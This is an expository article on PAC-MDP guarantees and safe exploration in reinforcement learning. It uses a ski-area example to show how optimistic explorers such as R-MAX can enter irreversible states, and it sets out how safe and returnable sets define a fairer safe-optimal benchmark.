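# PAC-MDP optimality in safe exploration: why an agent must prove an exit path safe before it can claim near-optimal behaviour

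## Learning by trial when some mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, either a program or a robot controlled by one, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent is not told which action is right, so it tries different actions and comes to prefer those that have led to reward. Safe exploration is the study of agents that must learn this way when a single mistake can do irreversible harm, as when a robot helicopter crashes while practising.

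Researchers want such an agent to learn to act nearly as well as possible within a reasonable time, and to stay out of danger even while it is learning. A common standard for the first goal is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct" learning in a Markov decision process), which limits the number of steps on which the agent does clearly worse than the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) surveys the algorithms that meet this standard. An agent could learn by trying everything, or stay safe by never leaving a spot it knows to be safe, but the two goals conflict when it must do both, mostly over places that are easy to enter and hard to leave.

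### States, actions and value

A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of such a problem, describes an environment by its states, the actions available to the agent in each state, a reward for each action, and the probabilities of the next state. Moldovan and Abbeel point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that careful skiers avoid a slope that ends in a valley with no lift back up. A simple example is a ski area with three places, one of which is such a valley. The numbers in the example are arbitrary.

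| State | Action | Next state (probability) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot of the lift | ride up | top (1) | 0 |
| Top | marked run | foot of the lift (1) | 0.5 |
| Top | side slope | foot of the lift (0.95), valley (0.05) | 1 |
| Valley | wait | valley (1) | 0 |

Each row is a state-action pair, meaning a state and an action the skier can take there. The probabilities depend only on that pair and not on how the skier got there, which is what "Markov" means. The pair's support is the set of next states with non-zero probability. The marked run has a support of one state, the foot of the lift. The side slope has a support of two states, and this would be true even if the chance of ending up in the valley were one in a million. Safety arguments often depend more on the support than on the probabilities, because an agent that must never end up somewhere has to know every place an action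 could put it.

A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in each state. Only two are worth comparing here, always taking the marked run and always taking the side slope. The usual score for a policy is its discounted value, the expected sum of future rewards with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The sum is finite even though the rewards never stop, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the first twenty steps.

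From the top of the lift, with γ = 0.9, the marked run has a discounted value of 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.6, since the skier collects 0.5 on every second step. The side slope has a higher value, 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.81), or about 4.3, even though it eventually strands the skier for good, after twenty runs on average. Raising γ to 0.99 reverses the order, with about 25.1 for the marked run and 14.5 for the side slope, because the time lost in the valley now counts for more. Discounted value does not by itself keep an agent out of places it cannot leave, so a designer who wants that must specify it separately.

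### Estimating the probabilities from counts

An agent with the whole table could compute the best policy, but a learning agent lacks the third column. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, for example, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) give their agent every reward in advance, including which actions are immediately dangerous, but the agent must find out where the actions lead. It therefore has to explore by taking actions whose consequences it does not yet know. A skier who settled on the marked run on the first day would never learn how rewarding or risky the side slope is. R-MAX, one of the best-known exploration algorithms, encourages exploration through optimism. It adds a bonus as large as the highest possible reward to any action the agent does not yet know well, which draws the agent towards actions it has rarely tried.

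The agent keeps counts of what happens in its trials. Let n(s, a) be the number of times it has taken action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′) the number of those tries that ended in state s′. The natural estimate of the probability of s′ is n(s, a, s′)/n(s, a). Suppose the skier has come down the side slope twenty times and reached the lift every time. The estimated probability of ending up in the valley is then 0/20 = 0, which is wrong. If the true risk is 5 per cent, twenty safe descents in a row will still happen more than a third of the time.

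A confidence interval puts a width on such an estimate. Roderick and colleagues use one that covers all the next-state probabilities of a pair at once. Add up, over every possible next state, the absolute difference between the estimate and the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total is no more than

√( 2 [ln(2^|S| − 2) − ln δ] / n )

where |S| is the number of states, n the number of tries, and δ the chance of error that the designer is willing to accept. The width shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many tries. With three states and δ = 0.05, twenty tries give a width of 0.69. If the valley really had probability p, an estimate of zero would be off by p at the valley and by another p at the lift, 2p in all, so the twenty clean runs rule out only values of p above about 0.35. A hundred clean runs bring that down to 0.15, and it takes 958 to get below 0.05. The bound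 is a cautious one, since it has to hold for every next state together; a direct calculation for the valley alone would need 59 clean runs.

The 95 per cent describes the method, not the slope, and means that intervals built this way miss the true value at most one time in twenty. An agent that keeps an interval for each of thousands of state-action pairs must therefore choose a far smaller δ for each one, for all the intervals to be correct at once.

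The interval never shrinks to zero, however many clean runs the skier makes, so counting alone cannot prove that the valley lies outside the support. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a number τ (tau) such that every transition is either impossible or has a probability of at least τ. If τ is 0.05, a skier with 958 clean runs has shown that the slope cannot lead to the valley, up to the accepted chance of error, because no probability between 0 and 0.05 is possible. Some such τ always exists in an MDP with finitely many states, but a real designer may not know its value and would have to defend the one they chose.

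### Ergodicity

These calculations are flawed as advice to a skier because, at a true risk of 5 per cent, the skier reaches the valley after about twenty runs and can't collect any more data. Somebody would have to bring the skier back each time to collect a thousand tries of such a slope.

Much of the theory of exploration avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. Informally, they write, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The ski area is ergodic in this sense only without its valley. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) quote a stricter textbook definition, which they call quite restrictive. It requires the agent to keep coming back to every state under every fixed policy. The ski area fails this condition even without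 the valley, because a skier could sit down at the foot of the lift and stay there. Roderick and colleagues, like Moldovan and Abbeel, require only that a way exists. They call a set of state-action pairs "communicating" when the agent can get between any two of its states without leaving the set.

The assumption is convenient because it limits how much reward a mistake can lose. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define the diameter D of an MDP so that, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. Their algorithm's regret, the total reward it misses compared with an optimal policy, is at most roughly D × S × √(A × T) over T steps, with S states and A actions per state. An agent with that guarantee can try any action, since it can recover from any mistake in about D steps, and its average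 loss per step approaches zero because √T grows more slowly than T. If the MDP includes the valley, D is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, go further, arguing that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. One way to do this is to assume a communicating MDP, and another is to let the experimenter return the agent to the start from time to time. A less obvious way is to judge the agent only from the states it has reached. Once the skier is in the valley, waiting is as good as any other action, so the skier counts as doing perfectly well. PAC-MDP also judges the agent from its current state, which is why a PAC-MDP guarantee can hold without ergodicity as long as safety is not required.

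*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists communicating or ergodic MDPs, periodic restarts, and known lower bounds on how often the agent visits each state among the usual assumptions of exploration analyses, but its own analysis needs none of them. It shows that the agent visits every reachable state-action pair often enough to estimate it well. That includes any reachable pair that causes irreversible harm, so the result does not make exploration safe.

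Few physical systems are ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter that cannot recover on its own after a crash. A workshop version of the same work, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describes a crawler robot that gets stuck in the rubble of an earthquake site, where it may be undamaged but unable to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated ordinary explorers in such places. In one test, every square of a grid has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. A version of R-MAX goes down somewhere it cannot climb out of before it has seen the whole map. In another test, a simulated rover on real Martian terrain data can take slopes of up to 45 degrees downhill but only 5 degrees uphill. The ordinary explorer, though designed only to explore, soon gets stuck in a crater and covers less ground than one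 that requires a good chance of getting back. They chose terrain with one-way drops, so the tests show how an explorer gets trapped but not how common the problem is.

Averages can hide this sort of loss. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A detour takes 20 steps and carries no risk. The direct route has the higher expected score per trip, about 89 points against 80. Yet after a hundred trips, the robot on the direct route has only a 37 per cent chance of still working, and its expected lifetime earnings are about 8,900 points, however long the experiment runs. The robot on the detour passes that total on its 112th trip.

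Dropping the assumption of ergodicity without replacing it leaves the agent with no way to choose. Plaut and colleagues show this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward for ever, the other leads to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell them apart beforehand. Trying an action risks permanent low reward, but avoiding it may mean missing permanent high reward, so the agent needs outside help. Plaut and colleagues supply a mentor whom the agent can ask. Roderick and colleagues give the agent a set of actions that it knows to be safe from the start, together with information about which actions elsewhere behave alike, so that it can practise safely and gradually expand the set.

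Roderick and colleagues argue that an agent can take only actions it has proved safe and still fail to behave near-optimally. Suppose that the valley has a safe track back to the lift, but the skier has no proof that it is safe. The skier must then stay put, and there may be nothing in the valley to practise on that would supply the proof. If so, the skier falls short of the best safe policy at every step, for ever, because that policy would take the track and go back to skiing. They conclude that an agent that must stay safe cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour if it enters regions whose exit it has not proved safe.

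## What PAC-MDP counts as near-optimal behaviour

An agent that knows nothing about its environment has to try actions, some of which will turn out badly, so no learning algorithm can match the best policy from the first step. PAC-MDP therefore allows a limited number of poor steps. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, called the number of poor steps the sample complexity of exploration, and Strehl and colleagues define PAC-MDP in terms of it.

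### Counting poor steps

A step t is a poor step if

V^L(h_t) < V\*(s_t) − ε

On the right, s_t is the agent's state at step t, and V\*(s_t) is the optimal value, meaning the discounted value of the best policy starting from that state. ε (epsilon) is a tolerance that the designer chooses, in the same units as value. On the left, L is the learning algorithm and h_t is its history of every state, action and reward up to the present. V^L(h_t) is the discounted value the agent can expect from step t onwards if it keeps running L, including reward lost to future experiments and reward gained from what L learns from them. Both sides are expectations, so bad luck alone does not make a step count as poor.

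An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for any ε above 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, the number of poor steps stays below a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1 − δ. S and A are again the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance that a run exceeds the bound. The term 1/(1 − γ) measures how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.9 it equals 10, which is also the highest value a state can have when no reward exceeds 1. The bound has to hold for every finite MDP of the given size and, as *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states, for every starting state. Kakade stresses that the bound does not depend on the length of the run, so it is the same for an agent that runs for a day as for one that runs for a year.

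In the ski area at γ = 0.9, a skier who always takes the marked run falls short of the best policy by about 1.7 at the top of the lift and 1.5 at the foot. If ε is 1, every step this skier takes is poor, for ever, so an algorithm that never explores is not PAC-MDP. If ε is 2, none of those steps is poor. Strehl and Littman (2008) point out in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* that the agent only has to follow a near-optimal policy on most steps, and never has to recognise that it has found one.

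### Why optimism keeps the count low

R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) is the simplest illustration of how an agent can meet this standard. In the version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, a state-action pair becomes "known" once the agent has tried it m times, where the designer chooses m. For known pairs, the agent uses its estimates of the reward and next-state probabilities. It gives every other pair the highest possible value, as though trying it led to maximum reward for ever. The agent follows the best policy for the resulting MDP and computes a new one whenever another pair becomes known.

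The proof that R-MAX takes few poor steps shows that at every step the agent either already acts near-optimally or is fairly likely to learn something soon.

1. The agent overrates the unknown pairs and has good estimates of the known ones. The value it computes for its current state is therefore at least V\*(s_t), give or take ε.
2. As long as the agent meets only known pairs, its policy really earns about what the agent computed, again to within ε.
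3. Rewards far in the future hardly count. After H = (1/(1 − γ)) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) steps, everything still to come is worth at most ε.
4. Let p be the probability that the agent tries an unknown pair within the next H steps, and Vmax the highest possible value. Trying one can upset the calculation by at most 2Vmax. The agent's true value is then at least V\*(s_t) − 3ε − 2Vmax × p.
5. If p is below ε/(2Vmax), the agent is within 4ε of optimal. If p is higher, the step may be poor, but the agent has a real chance of trying an unknown pair. It can do that at most m times for each of the S × A pairs, so steps of this kind must eventually run out.

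Suppose γ is 0.9, Vmax is 10, and the designer wants the agent to be within 1 of optimal. Then ε in the proof must be 1/4, which makes H about 37 steps and the threshold for p equal to 1/80. At any moment, the agent is either within 1 of optimal or has at least a 1 in 80 chance of trying an unknown pair in the next 37 steps. In the worst case, it needs 80 such stretches on average, or about 3,000 steps, to try one unknown pair, and all of those steps count as poor in the proof.

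The number m must also be large, because small errors in the probabilities add up over a long future. Strehl and Littman show that if the estimated next-state probabilities for each pair have a total error of at most β, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the estimated value of a policy can be off by as much as γβ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, a total error of 0.01 can shift a value by 0.9. With three states and δ = 0.05, the confidence interval used for the ski slope requires about 96,000 tries of each pair to reduce the error to 0.01.

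### How R-MAX and MBIE differ in what they explore

R-MAX ignores its observations of a state-action pair until it has tried the pair m times. If m is 1,000 and an action has led to a worthless state all fifty times it was tried, R-MAX still gives that action the highest possible value. Model-Based Interval Estimation (MBIE), the algorithm that Strehl and Littman analyse, uses the evidence from the first try onward. It puts a confidence interval around the reward and next-state probabilities of each pair, considers every MDP that fits inside those intervals, and acts as if the most favourable one were the true MDP.

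To find the most favourable probabilities for a pair, MBIE moves half the width of the interval onto the best next state and takes the same amount away from the worst ones. Twenty tries in the ski area gave a width of 0.69, so MBIE could move up to 0.35 of probability. As the number of tries grows, the interval shrinks and MBIE can move less probability. The agent drops an action once even its optimistic value is lower than an alternative's. A simpler variant, MBIE-EB, instead adds to each estimated value a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of tries.

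Roderick and colleagues based their algorithm on MBIE, which they describe as exploring only states that might lie on the way to the goal, whereas R-MAX explores the state-action space exhaustively. Rao and Whiteson, who propose another PAC-MDP algorithm called V-MAX, write that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because its first moves in each state are random, and that MBIE needs careful tuning and has weaker bounds. However, the bound Strehl and Littman prove for MBIE matches the basic R-MAX bound apart from logarithmic factors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that MBIE's bounds are weaker.

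Neither algorithm is cautious. An agent running MBIE may avoid a dangerous action because it sees no possible gain in it, but if the gain might be large, it will try the action however bad the other possible outcomes are.

### How large the bounds are

Strehl and colleagues give upper bounds for R-MAX and for Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that stores one value per state-action pair and doesn't model the transition probabilities. They also prove a lower bound on the number of poor steps any algorithm must take in the worst case. The last column of the table applies each formula to an MDP the size of the ski area, with three states and up to two actions, at γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only rough scale.

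| Bound | Formula | Three states, two actions |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX, upper | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 18 million |
| Delayed Q-learning, upper | SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 600 million |
| Any algorithm, lower | SA / ε² | 6 |

The S² in the first row comes from the model, which stores a probability for each of S next states for each of the S × A state-action pairs. Delayed Q-learning avoids the square, but the other terms in its bound are larger. Strehl and colleagues left 1 − γ out of the lower bound to keep the proof simple, which accounts for part of the gap between the upper and lower bounds. They also warn that the upper bounds describe the worst case and can be far too high for problems that arise in practice.

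In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, for problems where each action has at most two possible next states, as in the ski area. Their lower bound holds for every policy.

### The comparison restarts at every step

None of these formulas contains the diameter D, so the R-MAX bound applies to the ski area, including the valley, as it would to any MDP of that size. D is absent because V\*(s_t) is the best value from the agent's current state, regardless of how the agent got there.

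For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works, so at γ = 0.9 it is worth 10. It has an untested button that would break it permanently, and a broken machine earns 0. The designer has given R-MAX only an upper bound of 2 on the reward per step, so R-MAX values any unknown action at 20. It therefore presses the button once it has learned that running the machine is worth only 10.

The press itself is a poor step, since the agent can now expect 0 and could have had 10. With ε = 1, some earlier steps are also poor, because the algorithm's value at those steps already includes the effect of the coming accident. A step taken k steps before the press falls short by 10 × 0.9^k, which is more than 1 for every k up to 21, so the accident accounts for at most 22 poor steps. After the press, the best possible value is 0 and the agent gets 0, so no later step counts as poor. The agent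 can no longer reach the state-action pairs that need a working machine, so the proof doesn't require them to become known.

The skier does even better by this count. At γ = 0.9 the best policy is to take the side slope every time, so a skier who follows it takes no poor steps, either on the way to the valley or after getting stuck there.

Strehl and Littman explain why researchers settled on a standard with this property. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads it permanently into one of two separate regions, one with large rewards and one with small. The agent has no information when it chooses, so a standard that penalised the wrong choice would penalise bad luck. Fiechter's early work avoided the problem by letting the agent return to a fixed start state. Kearns and Singh did without such resets, but required only that their algorithm, E³, end up with a near-optimal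 policy from the last state it reached. They could not require near-optimal value from the initial state, because the agent will inevitably make some early mistakes and, with discounting, can never make up the lost reward. Kakade's definition keeps the comparison with the current state but applies it at every step of the run. He says that the guarantee covers only "those states it happens to visit".

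Strehl and Littman also propose a measure called average loss, based on the rewards the agent actually receives. It too uses the optimal value from each state the agent visits as its benchmark, so the broken machine adds no loss after the accident.

The PAC-MDP criterion is a reasonable way to measure learning, since an agent in a bad state can still be learning as fast as could be expected. For the same reason, a PAC-MDP guarantee is no evidence that the agent will keep the machine working.

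### What regret counts

Regret does not restart in this way. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) defines the regret after T steps as T × g\* minus the rewards received, where g\* is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can achieve. For the machine, g\* is 1. If the agent breaks it at step 100, the regret is about 9,900 after 10,000 steps and keeps growing by 1 per step forever.

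No learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T in a problem like "Heaven or Hell", so regret analyses usually assume a communicating MDP.

Fruit and colleagues relax the assumption only for states that the designer lists but the agent can never reach. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem about driving out of a dip, the usual list of states includes a car at the far left edge moving right at speed, which is physically impossible. UCRL, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, optimistically assigns the highest reward to any state it has not visited and allows for a small chance of getting there. It therefore keeps trying to reach these impossible states, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

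The TUCRL algorithm treats a transition to an unvisited state as impossible once the agent has tried the state-action pair more than roughly √(t/(SA)) times by step t without reaching that state. With 100 pairs and 10,000 steps, the threshold is about ten tries. The threshold rises with t, so TUCRL sometimes treats these transitions as possible again. That works for regret, where the agent can correct a wrong guess later at the expense of some reward, but ten tries without reaching a valley would be poor evidence that a slope never leads to one.

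TUCRL's regret grows roughly as √T, and Fruit and colleagues describe it as suitable for any finite MDP. But they assume that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach, and the broken machine and the valley both violate this assumption. TUCRL's guarantee holds when there are states the agent cannot enter, but does not cover states it can enter and cannot leave.

### When the agent errs, and how badly

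Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that PAC-MDP does not limit when the agent acts poorly or how poorly it acts. With ε = 1, a step that falls 1.1 short of the optimal value counts the same as pressing the button.

In the original PAC setting, which Valiant devised for learning from examples, the learner makes all its mistakes in a training phase and then commits to an answer. Strehl and Littman argue that an agent in an MDP cannot work this way, because it may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the environment and will make mistakes when it gets there. One can limit the number of mistakes but not predict when they will happen.

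The complaint about the size of errors is harder to answer. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (*Unifying PAC and Regret*, 2017) object that a PAC guarantee holds for one fixed ε and does not limit errors smaller than ε, so an algorithm can fall short of optimal by more than ε/2 forever and still satisfy it. Many algorithms do something similar because they stop learning once they find a policy within ε of optimal.

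Regret has a related weakness because it adds all losses together. In Dann and colleagues' example of choosing drug treatments, a doctor would want to distinguish a few severe complications from many mild side effects, but total regret can be the same for both. An algorithm with the best possible regret bound could still give the worst treatment to infinitely many patients, as long as it did so less and less often.

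Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and an expected regret that always grows more slowly than T. Suppose two options pay 1/2 + ε and 1/2 on average. To have a finite PAC bound, the algorithm must eventually stop choosing the second option permanently. But if the second option instead paid 1/2 + 2ε, there is some chance that the early results would look the same. The algorithm would then abandon the better option and lose ε on average at every step after that.

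Their alternative, Uniform-PAC, requires that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ε at once, the number of episodes in which the agent falls short by more than ε stays below a polynomial in 1/ε and the other quantities. With high probability, an algorithm that meets this standard converges to optimal behaviour and has small regret. This does not contradict the theorem that rules out having both guarantees, because that theorem concerns expected regret, which also averages over the unlucky runs. Dann and colleagues show that their algorithm UBEV meets the standard. Unlike earlier PAC algorithms, it uses confidence intervals that remain valid however long the agent runs.

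Uniform-PAC separates large errors from small ones, which partly answers the complaint, but it gives no protection against lasting harm. It still allows a certain number of errors of the largest size. It also applies to tasks with fixed-length episodes that each start afresh, so an agent that broke the machine would find a working one at the start of the next episode.

### Agents that try everything

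A more serious criticism is that the exploration that a guarantee of optimality relies on may destroy the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a result of this kind for asymptotically optimal agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the optimal value shrinks to zero over time. They measure this gap from wherever the agent is, as PAC-MDP does, and remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally".

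The agents must achieve this in every environment that a computer program could describe, a class that includes far more than finite MDPs. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. They show that, under these conditions, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or no longer able to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that a capable agent in the real world always has some means of destroying itself.

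The proof rests on a lemma that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent has pressed a certain button nine times and never presses it again. In some possible environment that matches everything it has seen so far, a tenth press would bring maximum reward for ever. The agent would fall short for ever in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore press a tenth time, and the same reasoning applies to every later press. If each press has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving N presses falls towards zero as N grows.

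The theorem does not apply directly to R-MAX or MBIE, because an agent that knows it is in a finite MDP has fewer possibilities to rule out. R-MAX needs only m tries of each state-action pair, but this may not make it much safer, since m can be very large and, as on the side slope, a single try can do the harm. Cohen and colleagues consider it well known that algorithms designed for low regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps in environments that have them.

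One response is to give up the guarantee. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until an unknown time and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the switch never happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that the maximum is 1, trying the second action at the start has a value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed try at step 100, the value of another try is at most about 0.46, so the agent gives up, even though it might be missing a reward of 1 at every step. Cohen and colleagues call such behaviour reasonable, given what the alternative leads to.

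Mentee is a proposed agent that leaves its exploring to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing to defer. In a small simulated environment with a trap, it did better than both a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The danger of exploring then depends on the mentor, whom the designer has to trust not to do anything disastrous.

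Roderick and colleagues define Safe-PAC-MDP, which keeps the PAC-MDP count of poor steps and also requires that the agent never take a dangerous action.

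## What near-optimal means once the agent must stay safe

A claim that a safe agent behaves near-optimally must define "safe" and specify which policy the agent is compared with. The definition matters because an agent that has never taken a dangerous action may already be in a state where it will have to take one. The same careful agent can also look very good or very bad depending on the comparison policy.

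### Delayed danger

Roderick and colleagues mark dangerous actions with a negative reward, which their agent can look up before it acts. But a harmless action may lead to a state where every action is dangerous. Adding a ridge to the ski area shows how this delayed danger arises.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | ridge path | shelf (1) | 0 |
| Shelf | drop down | ledge (1) | 5 |
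| Ledge | jump | foot of the lift (1) | −1 |

Only the jump is dangerous, but anyone who takes the ridge path will have to jump two steps later, because a skier on the shelf can only drop to the ledge and a skier on the ledge can only jump. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes the same problem, in which an agent that moves only to neighbouring states it believes to be safe may still get stuck in a state with no safe actions.

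Safety has to be defined for sets of state-action pairs, because a rule that checks actions one at a time can miss that a harmless action leads to a state with only dangerous ones. A set is closed if, for every state its pairs can lead to, it also contains a pair with that state and one of its actions. A safe set is a closed set that contains no dangerous pair.

An agent that starts in a closed set and chooses only actions from that set never leaves it, because every state those actions can lead to also has an action in the set. This depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability, not on how large those probabilities are.

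If the agent knew all the supports, it could find the largest safe set by elimination:

1. Remove every dangerous pair. Here, that is the jump.
2. Remove every pair that can lead to a state with no remaining actions. The ledge now has none, so the drop from the shelf goes.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. The shelf is now empty, so the ridge path goes too.

The four remaining pairs are riding up, the marked run, the side slope and waiting in the valley. The side slope stays because waiting in the valley has a reward of 0, so being stranded there is not dangerous in this sense. A safe set therefore keeps the skier off the ledge but can still leave them stranded in the valley.

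The four pairs are not communicating, because nobody can get from the valley to the lift. The smaller set made up of riding up and the marked run is both safe and communicating.

### Risk per step and risk per run

An agent that learns from data can be wrong about which next states are possible, so researchers accept a small probability of an accident. It matters a great deal whether that probability applies to each step or to the whole run.

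Suppose each step carries an independent 0.1 per cent risk of an accident. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. Over 10,000 steps, an accident is practically certain. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, the agent would need to keep the risk per step to about 0.005 per cent. If the run never ends, any fixed risk above zero leads to an accident with probability 1.

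If the risks are not independent, we can infer very little about a whole run from a limit of 0.1 per cent per step. When the risk at each step equals that limit, the share of runs with an accident in the first 1,000 steps could be anywhere from 0.1 per cent, if the accidents all fall in the same runs, to 100 per cent, if each step's accidents fall in different runs.

*CC-VPSTO* (2024), a method for planning robot movements around obstacles, limits the probability of a collision anywhere along a trajectory, because a trajectory is unsafe if the robot collides at any time step. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) also supports a limit on the whole trajectory. Its agent explores for an unknown length of time before it can reach its goal, and its probability of staying safe throughout does not depend on how long that takes, as it would with a separate limit for each step.

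Roderick and colleagues require safety at every step of a run of any length. Closed sets make this possible because repeating an action adds no new risk. The agent can have an accident only if it has wrongly certified a state-action pair as safe. If it certifies 100 pairs, each with a 0.05 per cent chance of error, the chance of any error is at most 5 per cent, no matter how long it runs. This bound requires either confidence intervals that remain valid however often the agent checks them or a fixed number of checks.

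A much smaller chance of error need not require much more data. With the confidence interval used for the side slope, the skier needed 958 clean runs to rule out a 5 per cent risk at δ = 0.05. Making δ a thousand times smaller raises that to only about 2,340.

Papers on safe reinforcement learning define "safe" in many other ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. Some limit the expected total cost of an episode, which still allows individual episodes to exceed the limit, as *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape ($E^4$)* (2021) points out. Another limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any time in an episode. Two require the agent to meet the limit at each step with probability 1, which is equivalent to meeting it at every step of the episode with probability 1, because per-step risks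 of zero add up to zero.

One of the seven caps the expected number of visits to unsafe states but discounts later visits. With a discount factor of 0.9, a visit at step 100 has about 1/38,000 of the weight of a visit at the start, so a policy can stay under the cap and still be almost certain to reach an unsafe state later. Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe visits is at least as large as the probability of having any, so keeping that number below 0.05 also keeps the probability below 5 per cent.

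### Why the best policy of all is an unfair standard

Ordinary PAC-MDP compares the agent with the best policy of any kind. In the enlarged ski area at γ = 0.9, that policy takes the ridge path every time, collects the reward of 5 and then jumps. A skier who refuses to jump cannot come close to that policy's value. The next table compares the best policy under each of three rules with a skier who always takes the marked run, all starting from the top of the lift.

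| Policies allowed in the comparison | Best choice at the top | Value | Shortfall on the marked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any policy | ridge path | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Policies that never take a dangerous action | side slope | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Policies that also never risk losing the way back | marked run | 2.6 | 0 |

If ε is 1, every step this skier takes is poor under the first two rules, and none is poor under the third. Learning more would not change the result under the first rule, because even a skier with a complete map would have to jump to do better. A standard that every safe agent fails forever cannot be used to distinguish good safe agents from bad ones.

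Researchers normally compare the agent only with policies that satisfy the safety constraint. Wachi and colleagues define the optimal policy this way for all seven meanings of "safe" they consider. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) measures regret against the best policy of the constrained problem. It allows poor performance during learning but requires safety in every episode.

The third rule is less common. Wachi and colleagues mention Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that an agent be able to return to its starting state, but do not include it among their seven formulations. Roderick and colleagues include a requirement to return because an agent that has to prove its exits safe cannot be expected to match a policy that does without exits.

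### What the agent must know at the start

Before its first step, the agent has no data about where actions lead, so any action could be another ridge path. As in "Heaven or Hell", two environments may look identical at the start, with a ledge to the left in one and to the right in the other. However the agent chooses, its chance of an accident is at least 50 per cent in one of them.

The agent therefore needs some prior knowledge, which Roderick and colleagues provide as a starting safe set. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) make a similar assumption in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, where a simulated Mars rover must learn which terrain is safe. They note that without a set of states known to be safe, the rover could not certify anything at the start and its first action would be unconstrained.

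For the skier, riding the lift up and taking the marked run make a suitable starting set. Sitting at the foot of the lift for ever would also be a safe set, but the skier would learn nothing about the slopes. The set should also be communicating, so that the skier can return to any part of it to practise.

### The returnable safe set and the safe-optimal policy

In Definition 5 of Roderick and colleagues, a state-action pair belongs to the returnable safe set if, after taking that action, the agent could follow some policy that leads back to the starting safe set with probability 1 and involves no dangerous action. The return can take any length of time. For example, if each attempt to follow a track back to the lift succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the skier where they were, the track still counts, because the skier can keep trying.

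A pair is returnable only if return is certain. The side slope is not returnable because it has a 5 per cent chance of leading to the valley. The ridge path is not returnable either, since the only way back is the jump.

The returnable safe set is closed, meaning that every state a returnable pair can lead to either belongs to the starting set or offers another returnable pair. Otherwise, a returnable pair could lead to a state with no safe way back, and its probability of return would be below 1. If the starting set is communicating, so is the part of the returnable set that the agent can reach from it, because the agent can always return to the starting set and leave again. In effect, Roderick and colleagues compare the agent with what is possible in a part of the environment that allows recovery from mistakes, without assuming that the whole environment is ergodic.

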